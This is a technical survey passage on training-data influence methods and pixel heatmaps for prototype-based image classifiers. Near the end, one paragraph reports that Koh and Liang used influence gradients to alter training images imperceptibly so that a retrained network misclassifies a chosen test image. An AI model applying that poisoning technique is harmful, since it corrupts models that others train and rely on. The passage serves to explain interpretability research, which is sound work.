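*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which avoids H by following the training process. If each training step used a single image, any fall in the test loss during a step could be attributed to that step's image. The amounts attributed to all the images would add up to exactly the total fall in test loss over training.

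Real training steps use batches of images, so TracIn approximates each image's share by multiplying gradients. It also uses a limited number of checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) instead of every step:

TracIn(zᵢ, z) = Σₜ ηₜ g(zᵢ, θₜ) · g(z, θₜ)

Here θₜ denotes the parameters at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The score is positive when reducing the loss on the training image also tends to reduce the loss on the test image.

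The choice of checkpoints affects the estimate. Gradients become small near the end of training. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did. When Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn to search for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, they found relatively more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

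Duplicate training images can each have a leave-one-out influence close to zero, but TracIn credits every copy for the training steps that used it.

In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of accounting into an exact decomposition of the network's output. They start with the untrained network's output and add a term for every training image at every step, plus a term for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. They average the test gradient along the line between the parameters before and after each step, rather than taking it at one point. Averaging over 100 points reproduced every classification decision of the three networks they tested. With ten points, agreement for one network fell to 74.8 per cent. Even an exact decomposition doesn't give the effect of removing an image, because without that image every later training step would have started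 from different parameters.

Gradient cosine similarity is simpler still, since it uses only the finished network. Bacha and George derive it from a small parameter change that reduces the loss on a training image by ε. The change reduces the test loss by about ε g(z)·g(zᵢ)/‖g(zᵢ)‖². Dividing by the lengths of both gradients instead gives a symmetric score between −1 and 1:

cosine score = g(z)·g(zᵢ) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(zᵢ)‖)

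Bacha and George chose this score because it takes little compute and had done best in an earlier comparison of similarity-based explanations. The score measures how a further training step on the image would change the test loss, which may differ from the effect the image had during training.

### An ordinary network as a sum over training images

The last layer of an ordinary network computes each class score as wₖ·f(x), where f(x) is the embedding of image x and wₖ is the list of learned weights for class k. Two methods rewrite these weights in terms of the training images, which makes the network look much like a prototype classifier.

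Representer point selection, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, retrains the last layer with a penalty λ‖W‖² on the size of its weights. Once training has converged, the gradient is zero, and each wₖ must be a weighted sum of training embeddings:

wₖ = Σᵢ αᵢₖ f(xᵢ), where αᵢₖ = −(1/2λn) ∂L(zᵢ)/∂sₖ(xᵢ)

and sₖ(xᵢ) is image i's score for class k. The score of a test image is then Σᵢ αᵢₖ f(xᵢ)·f(x), a sum of its similarities to all the training images. With the usual classification loss, αᵢₖ is proportional to 1 − p for images of class k and to −p for other images, where p is the probability that the network gives class k for that training image. A zebra photograph with a zebra probability of 0.99 therefore gets a small coefficient. A horse mislabelled as a zebra, with a probability of 0.2, gets one 80 times as large.

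DualView, the method of Yolcu and colleagues, replaces the last layer with an SVM that handles several classes. Fitting the SVM gives each training image a coefficient λᵢⱼ for every class j other than its own. The coefficient is zero or positive and indicates how much the image constrains the boundary with that class. The contribution of image i to the score of class k is

- (Σⱼ≠ₖ λᵢⱼ) f(xᵢ)·f(x) if the image belongs to class k
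- −λᵢₖ f(xᵢ)·f(x) if it does not

Suppose a zebra photograph has coefficients of 0.2 for "horse" and 0.1 for "cow", and its embedding has a dot product of 5 with that of the test image. The photograph adds 1.5 to the zebra score and subtracts 1.0 from the horse score and 0.5 from the cow score. Summing these contributions over all training images gives the SVM's exact class scores.

Images far enough on the correct side of every boundary have coefficients of zero, so DualView's explanations involve fewer images than those of representer points. The setting K controls how many. For CIFAR-10, fitting the SVM took less than a minute at K = 0.001 and about 61 hours at K = 100, while its test accuracy rose only from 84.2 to 86.2 per cent. In the main experiments, the SVM took 42 seconds to fit. DualView then needed 0.003 seconds per test image, compared with about 13 minutes for influence functions.

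These sums resemble SIC's, in which each support image adds its similarity to the class score. But the dot product also depends on the length of the embeddings, so an image can contribute a lot without being close to the test image. The SVM is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original layer. Yolcu and colleagues justify this substitution with theoretical results showing that, under certain conditions, ordinary training tends towards the widest gap between classes. The surrogate may still label some test images differently from the original layer.

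An image's contribution to the surrogate's score is also different from its influence. Removing an image whose coefficients are all zero and refitting the SVM would change nothing, but removing any other image could change the coefficients of the rest. Both methods hold the encoder fixed, so they account for an image's effect on the last layer but not its effect on the embeddings.

### Why the same images keep appearing

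Influence functions often return the same few training images for very different test images, and many of these training images are mislabelled or unusual. This happens because the training gradient g(zᵢ) is large when the network fits an image badly. In Koh and Liang's formula for a two-class classifier, an image's influence is proportional to one minus the probability the classifier assigns to its label. All else being equal, an image whose label has a probability of 0.1 has 90 times as much influence as one whose label has a probability of 0.99. Removing an image with a large gradient also shifts the parameters more, which is likely to affect many predictions.

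Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, correct for this by dividing an image's influence by a measure of its effect on the whole model. They propose two versions:

- g(z)ᵀH⁻¹g(zᵢ) / ‖H⁻¹g(zᵢ)‖, which limits how far the parameters may move
- g(z)ᵀH⁻¹g(zᵢ) / √(g(zᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹g(zᵢ)), which limits how much the model's losses may change overall

The first version ranks images by the cosine of the angle between the parameter shift and the test gradient. Suppose removing a mislabelled image would move the parameters by 10 units at 80 degrees to the test gradient, and removing a typical image would move them by 1 unit at 20 degrees. Their raw influences are in the ratio 1.74 to 0.94, so ranking by raw influence puts the mislabelled image first. Their cosines are 0.17 and 0.94, so the first version puts the typical image first.

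Barshan and colleagues used influence functions and RelatIF to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With influence functions, the 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different training images, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. With RelatIF, the selections included about 26,430 different images, and the average probability was 0.928.

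The images that keep recurring may really have a large effect on the model. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked image for each of 100 test images and retrained the model. Removing the images chosen by influence functions changed the model's parameters and training losses about ten times as much as removing those chosen by RelatIF. They suggest that high-loss images are useful to a developer debugging a model but make poor explanations for an ordinary user. A normalised ranking is therefore easier to relate to a particular test image, but its top image may not be the one whose removal would change the prediction most.

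Gradient cosine similarity has a similar effect because it divides by the length of the training gradient, but it doesn't use H, so it doesn't account for the resistance of the other training images. TracIn and representer points don't normalise in this way and can still give poorly fitted images very high scores.

### Faster and more accurate methods

Some newer methods aim to predict the results of retraining more accurately, and others aim to make the calculation practical for large networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes two that target the average behaviour of retrained networks. The datamodels method trains many networks on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output for a test image based on which training images were included. Each coefficient is the influence of one training image.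 TRAK needs much less computation. It treats a trained network as linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and averages the estimates over a small number of networks.

EK-FAC makes the influence function faster to compute by approximating the curvature matrix one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates it from two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the estimated curvatures using the training gradients. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approximation as the starting point for an iterative calculation named ASTRA, which is more accurate than EK-FAC and needs fewer iterations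 than the older iterative approach.

Researchers now often average these scores over several networks to reduce the effect of random variation between training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averaged over up to 20 networks for TRAK and 30 for EK-FAC in its CIFAR-10 experiments. The experiments also included SOURCE, a method intermediate between TracIn and the influence function. SOURCE divides training into segments and estimates the curvature in each.

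MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, works backwards through every step of a training run to compute exactly how the test loss would respond to a tiny change in each training image's weight. It doesn't need to approximate H. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of about 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1 per cent of the total) and retrained, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the resulting losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Because the test removed sets of images, it doesn't directly show how well MAGIC ranks single images. The computation is also exact only for a tiny change in weight, and removing an image entirely is a larger change.

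The method also requires a repeatable training run in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Many standard training procedures must be modified to meet this condition, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. This makes MAGIC hard to apply to an encoder published without the details of its training run.

Each test image needs its own backward pass through training, which takes about as much compute as training the network again. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed for many test images. One backward pass can measure the influences on a weighted combination of test losses, and their algorithms reconstruct the individual scores from a small number of well-chosen combinations. Of these algorithms, MAGE minimises the total error in the scores,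 so test images with large influences count for more, while SPELL gives every test image equal importance, which suits explanations of individual predictions better.

### Prototypes that move with the encoder

Applying these methods to a prototype classifier requires care with the test gradient g(z). In an ordinary network, changing the encoder moves the embedding of the test image, and the last layer's weights stay where they are. In a classifier with class-mean prototypes, the means move as well, because they are averages of embeddings from the same encoder. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

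dL/dθ = (∂L/∂f(x)) (∂f(x)/∂θ) + Σₖ (∂L/∂cₖ) (1/Nₖ) Σᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ

The first part comes from the test embedding. The second comes from the class means cₖ, and its inner sum runs over the Nₖ support images of class k.

Leaving out the second part can cause large errors. For example, suppose an encoder multiplies its input by a single parameter θ, currently 1, and the support inputs are 1, 4 and 10 and the test input is 6. The squared distance between the test embedding and the class mean is (6θ − 5θ)², and its derivative is 2. If we treat the mean as fixed at 5, the squared distance becomes (6θ − 5)² and the derivative is 12. This is six times too large because it ignores that the mean moves in the same direction as the test embedding.

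The second part is needed only for some classifier designs. Le and colleagues note that in prototypical networks, training differentiates through the class means. Other classifiers fix their prototypes before training, so those prototypes have no gradient with respect to the encoder.

The training gradient g(zᵢ) may also need to change. The influence function's derivation assumes that each training image has a separate term in the training loss. But a prototypical network learns from small tasks in which some images form the class means and others serve as test cases, so removing one image can change the loss terms of several others.

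Mitsuka and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring whole tasks, since the training loss is a sum over tasks. They calculate how giving a task more weight would shift the encoder's parameters, how that shift would move the class means, and how both changes would affect the test loss. To check the scores, they trained prototypical networks on 8,192 tasks, 1,024 of which contained random noise instead of images. The real tasks had a higher average influence than the noise tasks for about 96 of 128 test tasks on one image collection and 81 on another, where chance would give 64. The scores therefore give some indication of which tasks were useful, but they don't identify the images responsible.

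If a training image is also a support image, its total effect for small changes is the sum of its direct effect and its effect through the encoder. Wang and Sabuncu's support influence covers only the direct effect, while an influence function that leaves the support set unchanged covers only the effect through the encoder. For example, an image could raise the test loss by 0.3 directly and lower it by 0.1 through the encoder, for a net increase of 0.2.

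ProtoPNet's projection step also complicates the estimate, because it sets each prototype to the embedding of the nearest training patch. As long as the same patch stays nearest, we can differentiate the prototype like any other embedding. But a small change in the encoder can make a different patch the nearest, and the prototype then jumps to that patch's embedding. The gradient doesn't capture this jump, so estimating its effect requires repeating the projection with the changed encoder.

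## Heatmaps of what a test image and a prototype share

A prototype classifier computes only a similarity score, so drawing a heatmap requires a way to relate that score to pixels. ProtoPNet enlarges the small grid of similarities it already computes for each prototype. The resulting heatmaps are easy to read, but they can mark a much smaller area than the score depends on. Later methods restrict the area the score depends on, trace the score back through the network, or use layers that make the tracing exact.

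### How ProtoPNet draws its heatmaps

After the projection step, Chen and colleagues adjust only the last layer's weights, so each ProtoPNet prototype stays identical to the embedding of one cell in a training image. Projection moves the prototypes, which could change predictions. They prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their bound requires a gap of more than 13.8, or odds of over a million to one between the two classes. Less confident predictions may also stay correct, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

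ProtoPNet scores a test image against one prototype in three steps:

1. It computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cell embeddings in the image's 7 by 7 grid.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite.
3. Max pooling keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and discards the rest.

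With ε = 0.0001, a cell identical to the prototype scores 9.2. The score falls to 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. The sparrow photograph's similarities of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31, so the squared distance to the second prototype was about 16 times that to the first.

To make the heatmap, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of 49 similarities from before max pooling to the size of the photograph by interpolation. They then draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5 per cent of pixels, about 2,500 in a 224 by 224 image. They do the same for the training image that supplied the prototype and show the two rectangles side by side.

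This procedure always produces a rectangle, even when no part of the photograph resembles the prototype, so readers need to see the similarity score with the picture to notice a poor match. The heatmap can also highlight regions that did not affect the class score. For example, two cells with similarities of 3.9 and 3.8 look almost equally bright, but max pooling discards the 3.8. If the cells lie at opposite ends of the photograph, the rectangle may enclose both and everything in between.

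### What a grid cell depends on

A 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide, each covering about 2 per cent of the picture. The embedding of a cell depends on all the pixels in its receptive field, the part of the image from which information can reach it. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so the receptive field grows with depth. Two layers with 3 by 3 filters, for example, make each output depend on a 5 by 5 area. ProtoPNet's pictures nevertheless rely on the assumption, described in the review *This looks like what?* (2025), that each grid location can be mapped back to a patch of the input image.

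Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that most encoders people use with ProtoPNet have a mean receptive field of 100 per cent, so every cell can depend on every pixel in the photograph. The smallest mean receptive field among the encoders in the original ProtoPNet experiments was about 70 per cent, for VGG19. A rectangle around a bird's head may therefore mark the location of the best-matching cell even though the match also depended on the wing or the branch.

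Enlarging the grid into a heatmap also assumes that each cell corresponds to the same place in the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues note that transposing the grid, so that its rows become columns, would break this link. Max pooling ignores position, so every similarity and prediction would stay the same, but the heatmap would be reflected across the diagonal. Convolutional networks usually keep the layout roughly intact, so the heatmaps tend to look sensible, but enlarging the grid does not show whether a particular network has done so.

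A cell's receptive field contains every pixel that could have affected the cell, but even in a large field, some of those pixels may have had almost no effect. The argument therefore shows that the rectangle is unproven, not that it is wrong in every case.

### Restricting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet so that each similarity depends on a known and limited part of the photograph. They wrote an algorithm that computes the exact receptive field of every cell from a network's filters, strides and padding. They then cut standard encoders off at an earlier layer, where the receptive fields are smaller, and trained prototypes on that layer's output.

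PixPNet's heatmap starts with zero at every pixel. For each cell, the algorithm raises the pixels in the cell's receptive field to the cell's similarity, unless they already have a higher value. Where the fields of two cells with similarities of 3 and 5 overlap, the pixels get 5. If every cell depended on the whole image, every pixel would get the same value. The heatmap could not help locate a bird's head, but it would correctly show that the method could not narrow down the location.

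Restricting the receptive field costs some accuracy. These are the results of Carmichael and colleagues on uncropped photographs of 200 bird species:

| Encoder and last layer used | Mean receptive field, % of image | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3 | 72.9 |
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 |
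| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 |

A receptive field covering 9.7 per cent of a 224-pixel image has the area of a square about 70 pixels wide, which is small enough to separate a head from a tail. The most accurate versions have fields covering more than half the image, so their heatmaps can't locate an object part this precisely. The choice of encoder also matters, since a shortened ResNet-18 with a receptive field of 15.4 per cent was only 57.2 per cent accurate.

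Carmichael and colleagues also simplified the last layer. PixPNet computes a class's score by adding up the similarities to that class's ten prototypes, without weights. A full explanation of the score therefore has ten numbers, compared with 4,000 for ProtoPNet, which has a similarity and a weight for each of its 2,000 prototypes.

The test used to compare heatmaps started with an image of random pixels and restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by each map, until the similarity to the prototype returned to its original value. With VGG16 cut at the fourth pooling layer, this took 7 per cent of the pixels with PixPNet's map and 36 per cent with the enlarged grid. The result partly follows from the design, because PixPNet's map puts the whole receptive field of the best-matching cell first. It still shows that the enlarged grid left out pixels that the similarity depended on.

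### Part prototypes in vision transformers

Cutting off the later layers is less useful in a vision transformer. This type of encoder divides an image into patches and uses self-attention to let each patch draw on all the others at every layer, so after a single layer, the embedding at the position of a bird's head can contain information from anywhere in the photograph.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much part-based transformer classifiers rely on this mixing. For each region that a classifier uses in its explanations, they removed all other patches and encoded the region alone. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. The accuracies below are for the same 200 bird species.

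| Classifier | Usual accuracy, % | Regions encoded separately, % | After retraining, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The classifiers used more of the photograph than their explanations marked. But for some of them, the initial drop in accuracy occurred partly because their encoders had never processed isolated regions in training. PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy with retraining, so its regions contain enough evidence to identify most birds, even though the original classifier also used the area around those regions.

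Masking gave a similar result without changing how the encoder works. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a region's pixels with a flat colour, a blurred copy or noise, the part- and prototype-based classifiers still assigned that region 62 to 108 per cent of its original evidence, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, avoids the problem by encoding six parts of the object separately. It also encodes each pair of parts together and scores the pair separately, so information that two parts provide jointly does not count towards either part's score. The class score is the sum of the scores for parts and pairs. IsoPartFormer's accuracy was 91.9 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for the same model with unrestricted attention. Masking a part with the image's average colour left 5.9 per cent of its evidence, all of it from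 the coloured patch itself.

### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) leaves ProtoPNet as it is and replaces only the enlargement step. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation for this purpose. PRP starts with the similarity to one prototype and passes it back to the pixels, using a different rule at each stage:

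1. **Max pooling.** The cell with the highest similarity gets the whole score, and the other 48 cells get nothing.
2. **Comparison with the prototype.** Each number in the cell's embedding gets a share proportional to 1/(d² + ε), where d² is its squared difference from the corresponding number in the prototype.
3. **Convolutional layers.** Each unit passes its relevance to the inputs that raised its value, in proportion to their contributions. Inputs that lowered its value get none.
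4. **Pixels.** The last rule measures each pixel against the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, so that a black pixel can also receive relevance.

Suppose that in the second step the similarity is 6 and the embedding has three numbers, whose squared differences from the prototype are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25. Ignoring ε, the weights are 100, 25 and 4, so the three numbers get relevance of 4.65, 1.16 and 0.19, with the most going to the closest match. This rule also gives a large share to a number that is close to zero in both the photograph and the prototype, so some of the relevance may come from a pattern that both images lack.

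Unlike basic relevance propagation, the third step passes on only positive relevance. The resulting maps are easier to read, but they can't show which pixels reduced the similarity. If a branch across a bird's face weakens the match, PRP can't mark the branch as evidence against it.

Because PRP follows the network's connections, its maps are finer than a 7 by 7 grid and can mark separate areas that contributed to the same cell. For a prototype learned from horse photographs with a photographer's watermark, PRP highlighted the text, while the enlarged grid covered a whole corner of grass and text.

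The pixel-restoring test of Carmichael and colleagues gave mixed results for PRP. With a shortened ResNet-18, restoring the similarity took 4.1 per cent of the pixels when they were ranked by PixPNet's map, 25.4 per cent when ranked by PRP's and 96.8 per cent when ranked by the enlarged grid. With a shortened ResNet-50, PRP needed all the pixels and did slightly worse than the enlarged grid. A map that follows the network's connections can still rank the pixels poorly, because its designers choose the rules for dividing relevance.

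### B-cos layers

B-cos layers reduce the need for such rules. In an ordinary layer, each unit computes the dot product of its input x and its weights w, adds a constant and usually sets negative results to zero. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace this with a calculation that rewards an input for pointing in the same direction as the weights:

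output = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w))

The weights have length 1, and there is no added constant. If the input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.8, the dot product is 4 and the B-cos output with B = 2 is 3.2. If the cosine is 0.2, the dot product is 1 and the output is only 0.2. Training therefore pushes the weights to align with the patterns that matter for the task.

The same output results from multiplying every weight by |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ and then taking the ordinary dot product. For a given image these multipliers are known numbers, so each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

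f(x) = W(x) x

Each row of W(x) belongs to one output. Multiplying a pixel's values by their weights in that row and adding the products gives the pixel's contribution, and the contributions of all the pixels add up exactly to the output. The networks take six values per pixel: red, green and blue, and one minus each of them. Without the last three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could never contribute.

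The calculation works for any unit in the network as well as for class scores. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show which pixels activate the patterns that a network detects at intermediate layers, such as wheels or the colour yellow. Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos versions of standard convolutional networks and vision transformers are about as accurate as the originals on ImageNet.

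### SIC

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, combine B-cos layers with support images in the manner of a Nadaraya-Watson head. The encoder turns an image into an embedding f of 128 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. SIC compares f with the embeddings of three support images per class, the support vectors vᵢ, using a B-cos unit with the support vector as its weights. With B = 2, the score of a class is

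μ = b + (1/T) Σᵢ ‖f‖ cos²(f, vᵢ)

where b is a fixed constant and T is a temperature that scales the similarities. Suppose f is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the three support vectors point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the similarities are 1.8, 3.2 and 5. At T = 10 the support images contribute 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50, which adds 1 to the class score.

During training, Wolf and colleagues draw support images at random for each batch. After every pass through the data, they cluster each class's embeddings with k-means and replace each cluster centre with the nearest embedding of a training image, so each final support vector represents a real photograph.

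SIC computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. Unlike a Nadaraya-Watson head, it can therefore give every class a low score when a photograph resembles none of the support images. Separate probabilities also let it find both a cat and a person in the same picture.

An explanation from SIC has three parts:

- **Support evidence** is a number for each support image, equal to its similarity to the test image divided by T.
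- **The test contribution map** shows how much each pixel of the test image contributed to the class score.
- **The support contribution map** shows how much each pixel of a support image contributed to its own support vector.

The support map and the test map describe the same prediction, but the support map comes from passing the support image through the encoder on its own, so it is the same for every test image. If a support photograph of a dog shows its head and body, the map may highlight both, even when the test photograph shows only a head. A person has to compare the two maps by eye to find what the photographs have in common.

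Support maps can still show which features a classifier uses. In photographs of everyday objects from the Pascal VOC collection, the support maps for "cat" emphasised the eyes. A test photograph with only one eye visible received little support evidence, and SIC only just labelled it a cat. One support map for "TV or monitor" covered the keyboard as well as the screen, which suggests that the classifier uses the keyboard as a shortcut to the label.

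However, the support map shows only what the trained encoder extracts from the support image, not which training photographs led the encoder to detect eyes.

### What SIC's proofs cover

Wolf and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that satisfies six axioms, which Sundararajan and colleagues had proposed for feature attribution:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the output.
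- **Sensitivity:** if changing one feature alone changes the prediction, that feature has a non-zero contribution.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks with the same output for every input give the same contributions.
- **Dummy:** a feature that the output does not depend on has a contribution of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
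- **Symmetry:** two features that can always be swapped without changing the output have equal contributions.

They prove that B-cos contributions, and therefore SIC's maps, satisfy all six. The proofs treat the matrix W(x) as fixed while explaining a given image x. This makes the network linear, and the natural way to divide a linear model's output among its inputs is to multiply each input by its weight.

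However, the matrix changes with the image, so a pixel's contribution may not reflect the effect of altering that pixel. Take a single B-cos unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and an input of (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, all of it contributed by the first input. Setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Sensitivity therefore fails when the matrix can vary, because the second input contributes zero both before and after a change that alters the output.

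"Faithful" here means that the map exactly accounts for one pass through the network. Covering the highlighted pixels may not lower the score by the amounts shown. The map still guarantees more than an enlarged grid does, since ProtoPNet's heatmap values do not add up to anything the network computes.

SIC's accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks on two of three datasets. These are the results that Wolf and colleagues report, with balanced accuracy for the X-rays:

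| Dataset | Ordinary network, % | SIC, % | ProtoPNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, everyday objects | 96.7 | 97.0 | 89.3 |
| Stanford Dogs, 120 breeds | 87.2 | 83.5 | 74.7 |
| RSNA, chest X-rays | 79.8 | 79.1 | 78.7 |

The figure for ProtoPNet on dog breeds uses an improved training procedure; without it, accuracy was 49.2 per cent. A B-cos network without support images reached 85.5 per cent on the same breeds, so about half of SIC's loss of accuracy there came with the support images. On cropped photographs of the 200 bird species, SIC reached 79.8 per cent, while individual ProtoPNets ranged from 76.1 to 80.2 per cent.

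### Matching pairs of pixels

BiLRP shows which part of one image matched which part of the other, which two separate heatmaps can't do. It divides the similarity between the images among pairs of pixels, one from each image. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* for similarities that are dot products of two embeddings.

A dot product multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adds up the results. BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each of those numbers among the pixels of its own image. It then multiplies every pixel's share in one image by every pixel's share in the other, and adds up the products over the whole embedding:

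BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(fₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(fₘ, x′)

Here fₘ is the m-th number in the embedding, and ⊗ stands for multiplying all pairs. Suppose each image has two pixels and each embedding two numbers. In the test image, the first number divides into 2 and 1 and the second into 0 and 1. In the support image, they divide into 3 and 0 and into 1 and 1. The embeddings are then (3, 1) and (3, 2), and their dot product is 11. BiLRP divides it as follows:

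| | Support pixel 1 | Support pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test pixel 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Test pixel 2 | 4 | 1 |

The strongest link is between the first pixels of the two images. Adding up each row gives a heatmap of 6 and 5 for the test image, and adding up each column gives 10 and 1 for the support image. Unlike SIC's support map, the support image's heatmap here would change with the test image.

Eberle and colleagues prove that the pairs' relevance scores add up to the similarity in networks that use rectified linear units and have no added constants. In other networks, the total can differ. Their preferred rule for dividing relevance gives extra weight to positive connections. Without that extra weight, BiLRP reduces to a simpler method that multiplies second derivatives by pixel values and is more susceptible to the noise that builds up in gradients in deep networks.

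Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, which makes the result hard to display. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes the usual visualization, which draws links of different strengths between features of the two images. The computation is more manageable because each image needs only one ordinary relevance map per embedding number. An embedding of 128 numbers takes 256 maps for the two images, and Eberle and colleagues shorten the embedding in some experiments to save time.

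The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders. Applying it to a prototype classifier that measures distance takes an extra step, because the negative squared distance between embeddings a and b is 2a·b − ‖a‖² − ‖b‖², and only the first term is a dot product between the two images. The other two terms each depend on one image alone, so a map of the first term would leave out part of the reason one support image is closer than another.

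### Marking features that matter in both

A simpler approach is to score the importance of every feature in the test case and in its prototype, then mark the features that are important in both. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, do this for tabular data, where the features are columns such as age or blood glucose. They use SHAP, which estimates each feature's Shapley value for one prediction. They square these values and divide each square by the sum of the squares. For each feature, they then multiply the test case's result by the prototype's, and they mark the features whose product is above average. For one apple in a fruit-quality dataset, the marked features included ripeness and sweetness.

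Squaring removes the sign, so the method can mark a feature that supported the predicted class in one case and counted against it in the other. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make squaring optional and try other ways to combine the two importance scores. One is 1 minus the difference between the scores, which gives the highest possible value to a feature that is equally unimportant in both cases.

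The method has no direct equivalent for pixels. "Age" means the same thing in every row of a table, but the pixel at a given position may show a wing in one photograph and sky in another. Multiplying two heatmaps pixel by pixel would mostly highlight objects that happen to be in the same place. A classifier such as IsoPartFormer, which divides every bird into the same six parts, would provide features that can be compared across photographs.

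## Heatmaps of influence on the training image

An influence heatmap marks the pixels of a training image that are responsible for its influence on one test prediction. The influence score is a single number that depends on both images, so a feature attribution method can treat it as the output to explain and the training image's pixels as the input, with the test image and the network's parameters held fixed. The heatmap can reveal a feature that the test image lacks, such as the red square in the sheep photographs, which a heatmap over the test image could not show.

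### Changing the pixels of a training image

Koh and Liang gave the first formula of this kind for neural networks. They extended the influence function to estimate how the test loss would change if an altered copy z′ replaced training image zᵢ. Moving a small weight ε from the original to the copy shifts the parameters by −εH⁻¹[g(z′) − g(zᵢ)]. A full replacement means setting ε to 1/n:

change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ [g(z′) − g(zᵢ)]

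In the earlier one-parameter example with training values 1, 4 and 10 and a test value of 6, replacing 10 with 7 raises the test loss by an estimated 1.0. The actual increase, found by refitting the model, is 1.5.

If the alteration is very small, the difference in brackets is the derivative of the training gradient multiplied by the change in the pixels. The effect per unit change in each pixel is then

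−(1/n) g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∂g(zᵢ)/∂xᵢ

The last factor is a matrix with one column per pixel, and each column gives the change in the training gradient when that pixel changes. Without the minus sign, the expression is the gradient of the influence score with respect to the pixels, with H and the parameters held fixed.

Koh and Liang used the formula to attack networks. They changed a training image's pixels in the direction that most increases the test loss. The changed image looks the same to a person, but a network retrained on it can misclassify the test image. They also noted, in a single sentence, that the formula could help identify the features of a training image most responsible for a prediction.

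The version for larger changes suits masking. To estimate the importance of a watermark, for example, we could cover it with grey, compute the gradient of the covered photograph and put it into the first formula. Repeating this for every region would give an influence heatmap, which would require one training gradient per region but no retraining. However, the approximation works best for small changes, so it is less reliable when we cover a large area.

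### Training feature attribution

Bacha and George turned the idea into a method of explanation, which they call training feature attribution. In principle it can combine any influence score with any feature attribution method. They chose gradient cosine similarity and input gradients, which gives three steps:

1. Compute the cosine score for the test image and the training image.
2. Differentiate this score with respect to each pixel of the training image.
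3. Repeat both steps for noisy copies of the training image and average the maps, as in SmoothGrad.

The second step differentiates a quantity made of derivatives, so it needs a second backward pass through the network. In their main examples, Bacha and George used 50 noisy copies, with noise of 10 per cent of the pixel range.

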